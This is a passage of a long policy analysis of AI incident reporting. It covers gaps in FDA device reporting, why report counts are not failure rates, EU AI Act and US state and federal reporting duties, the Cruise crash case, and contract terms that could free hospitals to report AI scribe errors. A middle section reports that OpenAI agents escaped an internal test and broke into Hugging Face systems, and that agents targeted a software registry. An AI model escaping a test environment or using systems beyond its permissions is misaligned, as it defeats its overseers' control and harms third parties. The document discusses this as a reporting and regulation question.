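Part 803 applies only to products that are legally medical devices. The 21st Century Cures Act, which restricted gag clauses in health record contracts, also took several kinds of software out of the definition of a device, including administrative software and some tools whose advice clinicians can check. Many AI scribes probably aren't devices either. If a scribe isn't a device and a patient dies after it adds nifedipine to a note, neither the hospital nor the vendor has a duty under Part 803 to report the death, though a newer law on AI incidents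 might apply.

The rules for AI that academic hospitals build for their own use are also unsettled. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a 2026 proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of FDA, for Congress to write separate rules for these tools instead of regulating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated.

The duty to report also has a gap for model providers. A company that supplies a general-purpose model to a device maker usually isn't the device's manufacturer, so the duty falls on the device maker. Part 803 doesn't require the device maker to warn other companies that use the same model. Those companies might find the report in the public database, but only if they looked and the report identified the model.

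### Why the number of reports isn't a failure rate

The number of reports on a device depends on how often people use it, how often it fails and how many of the failures somebody reports:

reports = uses × failures per use × share of failures reported

The database gives only the number of reports. Two invented devices show how misleading this can be.

| | Uses | Failures per use | Failures | Share reported | Reports |
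| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Device A | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Device B | 50,000 | 1% | 500 | 4% | 20 |

Device B fails ten times as often as Device A but has only a fifth as many reports, so a hospital that chose the device with fewer reports would choose the less reliable one.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If Device A had 200 reports the next year, people might have used it twice as much, it might have failed twice as often, or hospitals might have begun to report 20% of its failures instead of 10%. More complete reporting would be good news, but it would look the same in the database as a doubling of the failure rate.

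A real increase in reports can also have several causes. GAO found that manufacturers filed about 75,200 reports in the four years to 1990 and 282,700 in the next four. FDA attributed the increase partly to better compliance and partly to reports about silicone breast implants, which made up nearly a third of the manufacturers' total from 1992 to 1994. The number of reports alone doesn't show how much more harm devices were causing.

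The number of reports may differ from the number of reported events. Of the 903 AI devices in Ren and colleagues' study, 552 were eligible for a scheme that lets manufacturers combine certain malfunctions in one summary report.

Researchers can sometimes find the number of uses elsewhere. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer* compared reports on a gel that doctors inject during prostate cancer treatment with the manufacturer's yearly sales figures. Sales are a reasonable guide to use for a product that each patient normally receives once, but a poor one for AI, because a hospital with one licence might use the software on ten scans or ten thousand. The vendor's logs would be much better, but the vendor may treat them as confidential.

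Even with an exact count of uses, a failure rate calculated from reports is only a minimum, because some failures go unreported. Hospitals reported only one in ten of Device A's failures, so dividing its 100 reports by a million uses gives a rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the true rate. To estimate the true rate, researchers would have to check a sample of uses themselves.

### What the device record implies about contracts

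Hospitals under-reported device-related deaths and injuries even though no contract could lawfully stop them from making the required reports. Removing gag clauses from AI contracts is therefore unlikely to be enough to make hospitals report most AI failures.

Contracts still matter when the law requires reporting. GAO reported that hospitals feared liability, and an indemnity that makes a hospital pay for its supplier's losses could add to that fear. The legal duty also covers only the most serious events, so a hospital can comply with Part 803 and still leave near misses and poor test results unreported because of its contract.

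GAO's 1986 survey found that hospitals were likely to report device problems to someone outside the hospital when the device was under a warranty or service agreement. A hospital has to report a fault to get a free repair, which would explain the link. The reports went mostly to suppliers and hardly ever to FDA, but the finding suggests that contract terms can encourage reporting as well as discourage it.

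No published study compares how much hospitals report under different contract terms. FDA has some of the information needed for one. Since 1996, manufacturers have had to state where each complaint came from, so FDA could find deaths that a manufacturer heard about from a hospital and check whether the hospital had also reported them. Researchers could then see whether hospitals with strict contracts left more of these deaths unreported. They would need the contracts, which are easiest to get from public hospitals. They would also have to start with devices that don't use AI, because FDA's database contains hardly any deaths linked to AI.

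## Laws that require reports of AI incidents

Newer AI laws fill only part of the gap that device law leaves. In December 2026, none of them would clearly require anyone to report the false drug entries in the hospital's notes. The European Union's AI Act will require organisations to report serious failures in some of the AI systems they buy, but not before December 2027. California and New York place reporting duties on companies that develop the most powerful models. A 2021 US order on vehicle crashes provides the best evidence of how companies behave once they have to report.

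| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Companies that sell high-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major infrastructure disruption, or breach of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches | National authority or EU AI Office | August 2026 on paper; probably December 2027 or August 2028 in practice |
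| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Organisations that use high-risk AI systems | The same events, or a risk of harm | Immediately for serious incidents | The seller and the national authority | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm, some injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, or dangerous deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
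| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Similar to California's | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
| US crash order | Makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance | Certain crashes with the system on shortly before impact | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for minor ones | Road safety agency, which publishes most of the data | June 2021; amended June 2025 |

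A hospital that ignored Article 26, or a model provider that ignored Article 55, could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether to fine public bodies. The Act's list of breaches that carry this maximum doesn't include Article 73, so national law mostly determines what a seller pays for failing to report. California can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the crash order, a company can owe about $28,000 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

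### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

Articles 73 and 26(5) apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is generally high-risk if its use is on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage. It is also generally high-risk if it is a product that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do, or if it helps keep such a product safe. The Act calls the company that sells a system under its own name the "provider". For an AI scribe, the provider is normally the application vendor, not the company that built the model.

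artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires the vendor to report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have done so. The first report may be incomplete. The vendor must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could hide the cause. This rule could preserve evidence that an update would otherwise destroy. But a scribe vendor may not control the model behind its product, and the model provider could change the model the next day.

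The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says that an AI system can cause a serious incident indirectly. In one example, a system misreads a medical image, and a doctor who relies on the result makes a harmful treatment decision. By the same reasoning, a false drug entry could cause a serious incident even though a doctor signed the note. Serious harm includes anything that puts a patient in hospital or prolongs a hospital stay.

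However, the draft excludes incidents that result from users' "unexpected errors". Scribe contracts make clinicians responsible for checking notes, so a vendor could argue that the hospital's failure to check caused the harm. The hospital could reply that a tired doctor can be expected to miss one line in a fluent note. The draft doesn't settle whether such an oversight is "unexpected", which could decide whether many scribe errors are reportable.

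If the pharmacist stops the order in time, there is no serious incident because nobody was harmed, but a second trigger in Article 26(5) might still apply. A deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must tell the seller or distributor and the authority, and must stop using the system. This covers some near misses and defects. It also discourages reporting, because a hospital that reports a risk loses the use of the tool.

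The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft after that deadline, consulted on it until 7 November 2025, and appears not to have adopted a final version. Hospitals and vendors therefore still lack an official answer on what "user error" means.

### The postponed dates

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

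The delay covers Article 26 but not Article 73, which is in a different chapter, so sellers have formally had to report serious incidents since 2 August 2026. But this duty applies to almost nothing yet, because the delay also covers the rules that define which systems are high-risk. The most natural reading is that reporting under Article 73 starts when those rules take effect, though the regulation doesn't say so explicitly.

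Older systems may stay exempt for much longer. If a vendor puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only after its design changes significantly. The vendor can keep selling new copies of the same design without triggering the rules. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. This may include some public hospitals' tools, depending on whether the hospital counts as a public authority.

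A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the reporting rules for years, while a rival launched a month later would be covered from the start. It is unclear whether replacing the model inside the older tool would count as a significant design change, and a vendor that wants to avoid the rules has a reason to say it would not.

### The hospital's error under each law

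Suppose a hospital in the EU finds the false drug entries after August 2028, when all the postponed dates have passed. A patient took nifedipine because of one of the entries and spent a week in intensive care.

If the scribe only writes notes, it is probably neither on the list of sensitive uses nor a medical device. In that case it isn't high-risk, and Articles 26 and 73 don't require the hospital or the vendor to report anything.

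If the scribe is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, it is high-risk, but the vendor doesn't have to report the patient's injury under Article 73. For medical devices, that article covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and the vendor reports the injury under the EU's separate device rules. Article 26(5) has no such exception for deployers, so a hospital might have to tell the AI authority about an injury that the vendor reports only to the device authority.

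Because of the exception, Article 73 adds little to the reporting of injuries in hospitals, but it could add to the reporting of bias. One of the European Commission's examples of a reportable breach is a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of certain ethnic backgrounds. A diagnostic tool that often missed disease in one ethnic group might also qualify. But under the draft, a breach must significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, so a few suspicious cases at one hospital wouldn't be enough. Article 73 similarly covers only breaches of fundamental rights when a bank or other organisation already reports AI failures under an equivalent EU law.

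A hospital can also become the "provider" if it uses a general chatbot to sort emergency patients, because that use turns the chatbot into a high-risk system. The hospital would then have the seller's duties, including reporting under Article 73 where the device exception doesn't apply.

Article 55 contains the only EU reporting duty already in force that might cover the scribe's error, because it doesn't depend on whether the scribe is high-risk. It applies to general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, including the leading companies' most capable ones. If such a model made up the drug and the patient suffered serious harm, its provider arguably has to tell the AI Office. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these companies allows 15 days for serious harm to health and 10 for a death. But the provider would first have to learn of the harm, and Article 55 doesn't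 oblige the hospital or the vendor to tell it.

The American laws don't cover an AI scribe that fills a gap in the audio with a drug name. California's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Its other triggers for a report include injuries that follow the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, and the scribe's error involves neither. New York's amended Act follows California's approach, and the crash order covers only vehicles.

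### How sellers and developers find out

Most of these duties fall on companies that don't witness the harm. The vendor of an AI scribe sees its output but not the patient who takes the wrong drug, and the model provider may see neither. Some business customers arrange for the provider not to store their prompts or outputs, which protects patients' privacy but makes it harder for the provider to notice a pattern of errors.

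California's 15-day period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer doesn't have to report an incident it never learns about. A penalty for late reports might discourage developers from collecting complaints. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the state, but the law's definition of these incidents covers only extreme events.

The EU AI Act deals most directly with the risk that a provider will block a deployer's report. Under Article 26(5), deployers must immediately report a serious incident to the provider first and then to the authority, and the European Commission reads "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes on the provider's reporting duties, so a provider can't block a report by ignoring the deployer. The Act also requires providers to monitor how their high-risk systems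 perform in use, partly with data from deployers, and the Commission must publish guidance on this by September 2027.

The reporting duties won't work if staff don't recognise AI as the cause of an incident, and they give other hospitals little information. An authority that receives a report must take appropriate measures within seven days and notify the Commission, but Article 73 doesn't require anyone to publish the report or warn other users. They may hear nothing about a faulty product unless the authority orders a recall or issues a warning.

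Reports about the same incident may also go to two authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office will supervise most systems whose seller also developed the model, and will receive those sellers' incident reports. National authorities will generally still supervise the deployers of such systems. A hospital that reports an incident to its national authority would then depend on that authority and the AI Office to match its report with the seller's.

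### Which reports a confidentiality clause leaves free

The "required by law" exception in OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard contracts matters only for information the supplier gives the deployer in confidence, such as a fault notice. Even without the exception, a court would be very unlikely to enforce a confidentiality clause against a report that the law requires.

| Report | Does the law require it? | Can it include the supplier's confidential information? |
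| --- | --- | --- |
| A deployer tells an EU authority about a serious incident with a high-risk system, once Article 26 applies | Yes | Yes, as far as the duty extends |
| A hospital complains to an EU authority about a suspected breach of the AI Act | No | Not under this exception |
| A hospital uses California's public reporting channel | No | Not under this exception |
| A developer reports to California, New York or the EU AI Office | Yes | Yes, as far as the duty extends |
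| A robotaxi operator reports a crash under the federal order | Yes | Yes, as far as the duty extends |
| A hospital warns another hospital | No | No |

Anthropic's demand for notice and cooperation could delay a mandatory report, and a hospital with 24 hours to tell an authority can't wait for a long argument over wording. If Anthropic sold the hospital the system, the hospital has to inform Anthropic first anyway, so one message could satisfy both duties. If the hospital bought the system from a vendor, the vendor may need to notify Anthropic before sending its own report.

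None of these laws expressly voids a customer's confidentiality clause, whereas the American rule on certified health record software effectively does. The EU and California instead protect individuals who report. The EU's whistleblower directive covers people who report breaches of the AI Act that they learn of through their work, and a contract can't waive that protection. A pharmacist who reports could therefore have more protection than the hospital that employs them. But the directive protects only reports of legal breaches, and an AI scribe can add made-up drugs to a patient's notes without breaching the Act.

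SB 53 forbids frontier developers to use contracts or policies that stop employees whose job is to deal with critical safety incidents from telling the authorities about catastrophic risks or violations of the law. The hospital's staff work for a customer, so this protection doesn't apply to them.

### Agreements between vendors and their suppliers

Article 25(4) of the AI Act is the only provision in these laws that dictates part of an AI supply contract. The seller of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model or component for it. The agreement has to specify the information, technical access and other help the seller needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

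A seller can't investigate a serious incident properly without knowing which model version was running and whether the provider had seen the same fault elsewhere. Article 25(4) gives the seller a strong argument for a contract that requires the provider to share both. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's AI and compliance teams on an abstract recruitment system built on another company's model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, they conclude that gaps in the model provider's disclosures can keep the seller from collecting evidence of compliance, and can then leave the deployer struggling to oversee the system. The work covers one sector and a simplified system, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

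The Omnibus strengthened the provision by naming AI models explicitly and setting the same maximum fine for breaching it as for breaching Article 26. The provision still has three weaknesses for the hospital. It applies only to high-risk systems, so the suppliers of most scribes could ignore it. It governs the contract between the vendor and the model provider, and gives the hospital no right to see what the provider disclosed. The delay also applies to it, so it takes effect in December 2027 or August 2028.

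A related rule in Article 25(2) comes closest to requiring a supplier to warn others about defects. When somebody turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original seller must tell them about "known limitations and failure modes". That would help the hospital that used a chatbot for triage. But the seller is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers may not make this change, which it could probably do with one sentence in its usage policy.

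The Act also allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms for the agreements under Article 25(4). The Omnibus left that power in place, but the AI Office appears not to have published any terms by early December 2026. The Commission has hosted model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, last updated in March 2025, but these cover the contract between buyer and seller. Without model terms, large model providers will probably draft the agreements, and a small scribe vendor will have little power to change them. The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 25 and 26, and these could explain how the duty to share information fits with a confidentiality clause.

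### The EU's first reports

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission appears not to have published a count of incident reports, so the public record consists of individual cases that journalists have covered.

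OpenAI told the AI Office about an incident in July 2026 in which its models escaped from an internal test and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. But it did not formally report an incident in May in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers revealed that incident in September. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no official report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv says OpenAI also didn't report that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

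OpenAI may not have broken the law in either case. It said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. The EU AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents, and it is unclear about how serious an event must be when nobody has proved any harm. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that similar events in future may not have to be reported.

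*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office has since begun to look into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked other companies, though lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

These cases provide little evidence about customers' contracts, because the failures involved the companies' own agents and no hospital or bank had to decide whether to pass on a complaint. But they show that a developer with full access to its own records can leave an incident unreported until outsiders find it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. That policy should make reporting easier, but it didn't remove the uncertainty over what OpenAI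 had to report.

California hasn't published a count of reports either. Its Office of Emergency Services has to release its first anonymised summary by 1 January 2027, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. New York's reporting duty hasn't started.

### Five years of crash reports

In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered more than 100 companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. The order applied if the system had been on within 30 seconds of the crash. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day of learning of them.

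NHTSA's first results, published in June 2022, covered about ten months and included 392 crashes of vehicles with driver assistance and 130 of vehicles with automated driving. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392, or 70%, and Waymo for 62 of the 130. The database has since grown to several thousand reports.

Tesla's share doesn't mean that its system was the most dangerous. Tesla had far more cars with driver assistance on the road than most rivals, and those cars sent crash data back to the company automatically. A manufacturer whose cars don't do this might learn of a crash only from a customer, a lawsuit or the police. NHTSA warned readers not to use the figures to compare companies.

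The order also addresses the split between suppliers and users by applying to operators as well as manufacturers. A company that runs a robotaxi service has to report crashes even if it bought the driving system from another company, so NHTSA can compare the two companies' accounts. Hospitals and scribe vendors have no equivalent duty in the United States.

The public doesn't see everything that companies report to NHTSA. Companies may ask the agency to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the vehicle was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written description of the crash. Waymo generally let NHTSA publish its descriptions, while Tesla had its withheld, including those of crashes involving its robotaxis in Austin in 2025.

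Without the description, a reader may know that a car hit a cyclist at 20 miles an hour but not whether the system failed to detect the cyclist or another driver pushed the car off course. Other users also need the version to tell whether a later update fixed the fault. *The Washington Post* sued NHTSA for withheld data, and Tesla argued in 2025 that releasing it would help competitors judge its technology. The same information would also help buyers. Confidentiality can therefore keep other users uninformed even when the regulator receives a complete report and no customer has signed a gag clause.

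NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report serious crashes. They must file a monthly report of a minor crash involving automated driving only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000, and they no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing. The longer deadline may produce better reports because companies can check their data first, but NHTSA will no longer receive reports of some minor crashes that could have given an early sign of a defect.

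Reports also arrived late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports had come several months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

### What Cruise left out

The best-documented case of incomplete reporting under the order involves Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking them into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit them and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet.

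Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day but did not mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian. The dragging was the most important fact for assessing the software, because the human driver was largely at fault for the first collision, but the software made the car move again afterward.

| Authority | Penalty | Year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | 2024 |
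| NHTSA | $1.5 million | 2024 |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 | 2024 |

Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report, and agreed to closer supervision by NHTSA. The fines came to about $2.1 million, but the other consequences were much more serious. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash, and Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024.

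Cruise had developed the driving system and ran the service itself, so no supplier's confidentiality clause kept it quiet. The case is good evidence that a company can withhold crucial facts for its own reasons, even under a clear legal duty. It also shows that the number of reports can be a misleading measure of openness, since Cruise's report arrived on time and would have looked compliant in a database.

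The authorities could prove the omission because the car's cameras had recorded what happened. A scribe that deletes its audio leaves no such record. A crash on a city street also attracts witnesses, while a false drug entry may go unnoticed. If regulators had only a 10% chance of catching an omission, a fine of $1.5 million would have an expected cost of $150,000, which is less than the $200,000 that disclosure cost the hospital without an indemnity in the earlier invented example.

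### Comparing reports before and after a law starts

Researchers can't tell whether the crash order increased reporting, because nobody kept a comparable national count before June 2021. The 2025 amendment is easier to study, but comparing raw totals from before and after it would be misleading because some crashes no longer have to be reported. For example, if companies filed 100 driver-assistance reports a month before the change, and 20 were for crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed, the total could fall to 80 without any change in safety or honesty. Researchers should first exclude the older crashes that wouldn't qualify under the new rules, then adjust for the distance the vehicles travelled.

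California's first summary will also be hard to interpret, because the events it covers should be very rare and the count may well be zero. If reports arrive independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in a year is e^(−λ). That chance is 5% when λ is about 3, so a year with no reports is still compatible with an average of up to three reports a year. If developers reported only a third of their critical incidents, the true average could be as high as nine incidents a year.

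The EU's delayed dates allow a better comparison, between systems that go on sale shortly before 2 December 2027 and similar ones launched shortly after. Only the later systems fall under the reporting duty from the start. The two groups might differ in other ways, because a vendor that expects trouble has a reason to launch early. Researchers would also need another source of failure data, such as deployers' internal records, because there would be no mandatory reports on the older systems.

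Even a clear increase in reports wouldn't show how much contracts had affected reporting before, because a new law also changes what staff know, what managers fear and where people can send a report. The dates in the reports could help separate these causes. Article 73 refers both to when the seller becomes aware of an incident and, where applicable, to when the deployer does. If the EU's reporting form recorded both dates, researchers could measure how long deployers wait before telling their suppliers, and check whether deployers with strict confidentiality or indemnity terms wait longer.

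## Remedies and how well the evidence supports them

Four remedies could make it easier for a hospital to warn others about drugs wrongly listed in its AI scribe's notes: better contract terms, rules that void restrictive terms, channels that protect the people who report, and a legal duty to report. Nobody has measured how any of them affects the reporting of AI failures. The evidence, from consumer software, finance, aviation and medicine, shows that each remedy is workable but not how many more reports it would bring.

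### A carve-out for safety reports

A hospital and its supplier can agree to exempt good-faith safety reports from the rest of their contract. A short carve-out could read:

1. The Customer and its staff may report any failure of the Product that they reasonably believe affects safety, whether or not the law requires a report.
2. A report to a public authority or a confidential safety-reporting body may include the Supplier's confidential information. A report to anyone else may include the Product's name and version, its outputs, images of what users see, and the Customer's own test results.
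3. The Customer will send the Supplier a copy of each report but does not need its permission. If a detail would help an attacker, the Customer will keep it out of public reports for up to 90 days while the Supplier repairs the fault.
4. A good-faith report is not a breach. The Supplier will not suspend, end or decline to renew the contract because of one.
5. A good-faith report does not reduce any indemnity that the Supplier owes. The Supplier will not use it as proof that the Customer knew of a fault, provided the Customer takes reasonable steps to prevent further harm.
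6. The Supplier may pass on to its customers any warning about a defect that it receives from its own suppliers, and will obtain the rights it needs to do so.

Paragraph 1 covers voluntary reports, which the "required by law" exceptions in OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms leave out. It protects a pharmacist who reasonably but wrongly blames the scribe, but not someone who makes up a complaint.

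Paragraph 2 sets two levels of protection, much like the federal rule on health record software. The hospital could send a supplier's confidential fault notice to a regulator but not to a newspaper. It could share its own findings with anyone and name the product. Naming the product is currently risky under OpenAI's publicity clause.

Paragraph 3 gives the supplier notice but no veto. Software security researchers often wait about 90 days before publishing a flaw so the vendor can fix it. The same delay makes sense if a hidden instruction can make a scribe reveal patients' records. An attacker gains little from knowing that a scribe sometimes invents drug names, so the hospital could publish that at once.

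Paragraph 4 forbids retaliation, but a hospital may struggle to prove it, because some standard contracts let the supplier terminate on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. A stricter version could presume retaliation if the supplier terminated within six months of a report, unless the supplier showed otherwise.

Paragraph 5 preserves a customer's indemnity after it reports a failure. Suppliers' copyright indemnities exclude outputs that the customer knew were infringing, and a written report is good evidence that the customer knew. In the earlier invented example, a hospital that lost its indemnity whenever it disclosed a failure faced $300,000 in added expected costs. Paragraph 5 would reduce that to zero. The requirement to take reasonable steps prevents a hospital from reporting a dangerous scribe and then continuing to use it unchanged at the supplier's expense.

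The hospital would first have to negotiate an indemnity for patient injuries, which the large AI providers don't currently offer. Without one, disclosure would still cost the hospital $200,000 in the example.

Paragraph 6 covers cases where a provider tells a scribe vendor in confidence about a bad model update. Without that paragraph, the vendor can't tell the hospital what it knows, so the hospital's freedom to speak is of little use.

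### What the model contracts offer

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) would let a public hospital audit its supplier once a year, or after a substantial change to the system, and publish the conclusions. The hospital would pay the supplier's reasonable costs unless the audit showed that the supplier had failed to meet its obligations. An optional clause would also let the hospital share the technical documentation, including test reports and the system's accuracy for particular groups of people.

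The clauses don't mention the hospital's own incident reports, and the supplier's indemnity covers intellectual property and data protection but not injuries. They also contain no confidentiality term, so that would come from the wider contract, where it could conflict with the right to publish. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, criticises the accompanying commentary for giving buyers little help in fitting the clauses into that contract. Most AI scribes probably aren't high-risk, so a hospital would more likely start from the lighter version described in the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*.

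The Society for Computers & Law's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* are sample clauses that lawyers in Britain wrote for commercial parties. They require either party to tell the other as soon as possible when it finds that the system probably caused a serious incident. The supplier must also give the deployer copies of any reports it sends to the authorities about the deployer's use. A deployer that took reasonable care isn't liable to the supplier for the incident, which should make it less afraid to report one.

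One of the society's optional clauses could discourage reporting if a buyer copies the template carelessly. If the parties agree that the product isn't an AI system under the EU's AI Act, neither may "suggest otherwise to any third party". The clause has no exception for regulators. A matching clause about general-purpose models has an optional exception, but only for when the law compels a party to speak. A hospital that signed the first clause and later told an authority that the Act did apply could be in breach.

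The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* also lists a template vendor agreement from the GovAI Coalition, a group of American public agencies started by the city of San José. The coalition also publishes a fact sheet on which vendors tell buyers how they trained and tested a system. A buyer would still need something like paragraph 2 to pass on anything the vendor marked as confidential. The federal versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts have no such paragraph, even though the government is a large customer.

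### Who could obtain the carve-out

State governments are also large buyers, but few provisions in their AI contracts deal with transparency. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. It classed 77% of the provisions as standard boilerplate, while 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. Some of the contracts last a decade or more, so a state that signs without a carve-out may have to wait years to add one.

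These figures don't show whether vendors refused better terms or nobody asked for them. The Open Contracting Partnership warns that unrealistic demands can prolong a negotiation or make it fail. A safety carve-out seems a modest demand, because Anthropic's commercial terms already place no general limit on what customers may say publicly about the company.

A small clinic that clicks "accept" can't negotiate, but it could benefit from terms that a larger buyer negotiates. Under a cooperative purchasing agreement, one state negotiates a contract that other states and local governments can adopt, so a single carve-out could protect many agencies. A bad confidentiality clause would spread just as easily. The Federation of American Scientists makes this point about contract terms in general.

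Even a well-drafted carve-out may change little if staff don't know about it. Confusion may also have limited the effect of the ban on gag clauses in health record software. A hospital could cheaply make staff more aware of the carve-out by printing its main points on the incident report form, where the pharmacist would see them.

### Rules that void restrictive terms

A rule that voids gag clauses protects customers who can't negotiate. Under the public policy doctrine, American courts can already refuse to enforce these clauses case by case, when the public interest against enforcement clearly outweighs the interest in upholding the contract. A hospital that had told a regulator about a dangerous AI scribe would have a strong argument. The result would be harder to predict if it had named the vendor on its website. In both cases, the hospital would learn whether the clause was enforceable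 only after breaking the contract. Many of these disputes would also go to private arbitration, so one hospital's victory might not reassure others.

The ruling in *People v. Network Associates* (2003), the best-known American case on benchmark clauses, was narrower than its result suggests. According to the decision, published by FindLaw as *The People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc*, the software company printed a notice on its disks and download page forbidding customers to publish reviews or disclose benchmark results without approval. In 1999 an online magazine reviewed the company's firewall, apparently after asking for permission and not getting it. The firewall did badly, and the company protested, quoting the notice.

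The court banned the notice because it could deceive customers. The notice presented the restrictions as "rules and regulations", but the licence agreement contained none of them and stated that it was the entire agreement, so customers could have thought that an outside law prohibited reviews. The court also called the language unenforceable but didn't explain why, as CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause* notes.

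The decision would therefore be of limited help to a nursing home that uses PointClickCare's scribe, because PointClickCare puts its ban on disclosing test results in the contract itself. The order's notice requirement may be a more useful model. Network Associates had to give New York's attorney general 30 days' notice before again restricting the publication of tests. A similar requirement for AI contracts would let a regulator object to a benchmark clause before customers signed it.

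Congress went further for consumers in the *Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016*. The Act voids terms in form contracts that stop a person from reviewing a product or assessing its performance, and makes it unlawful to offer such terms. The FTC, the consumer protection agency that enforces the Act alongside the states, says it can act even if a company never carries out its threats.

The Consumer Review Fairness Act covers only standard terms imposed on an "individual" who had no meaningful chance to negotiate. ZwillGen's *The Consumer Review Fairness Act May Require Changes to Your Online Terms*, a law firm's guide, concludes that the Act probably doesn't cover contracts between businesses. It therefore protects a patient who pays for a health chatbot, but probably not a hospital. A doctor who buys an AI scribe in their own name might be able to argue that they are covered.

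Congress could extend the Act to organisations, but it would also need to narrow the Act's exception for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Otherwise a vendor like Veradigm, which treats customers' opinions of its AI scribe as its own secrets, could claim that the exception covers the reviews the Act was meant to protect.

Securities law offers a closer model for reports to regulators. Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids any action to impede a person from telling the agency about a possible violation, including threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In an order against J.P. Morgan Securities, the SEC (2024) applied the rule to a release that at least 362 clients had signed in return for credits or settlements. The release let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact the agency on their own initiative. The firm paid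 $18 million without admitting or denying the findings. Debevoise's *SEC Brings Whistleblower Action* (2024) describes the case as the SEC's first of this kind over a firm's standard settlement agreements with retail investors rather than employees.

The release had much the same gap for voluntary reports as the AI providers' contracts. The SEC acted without needing to show that any client had kept quiet. The firm then rewrote the release and told the clients who had received it that they could contact any authority. An AI safety regulator with a similar rule could get thousands of contracts corrected this way. The SEC's own rule wouldn't cover a hospital reporting a faulty AI scribe, because it protects only individuals who report possible securities violations.

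### Whether AI companies could enforce their terms anyway

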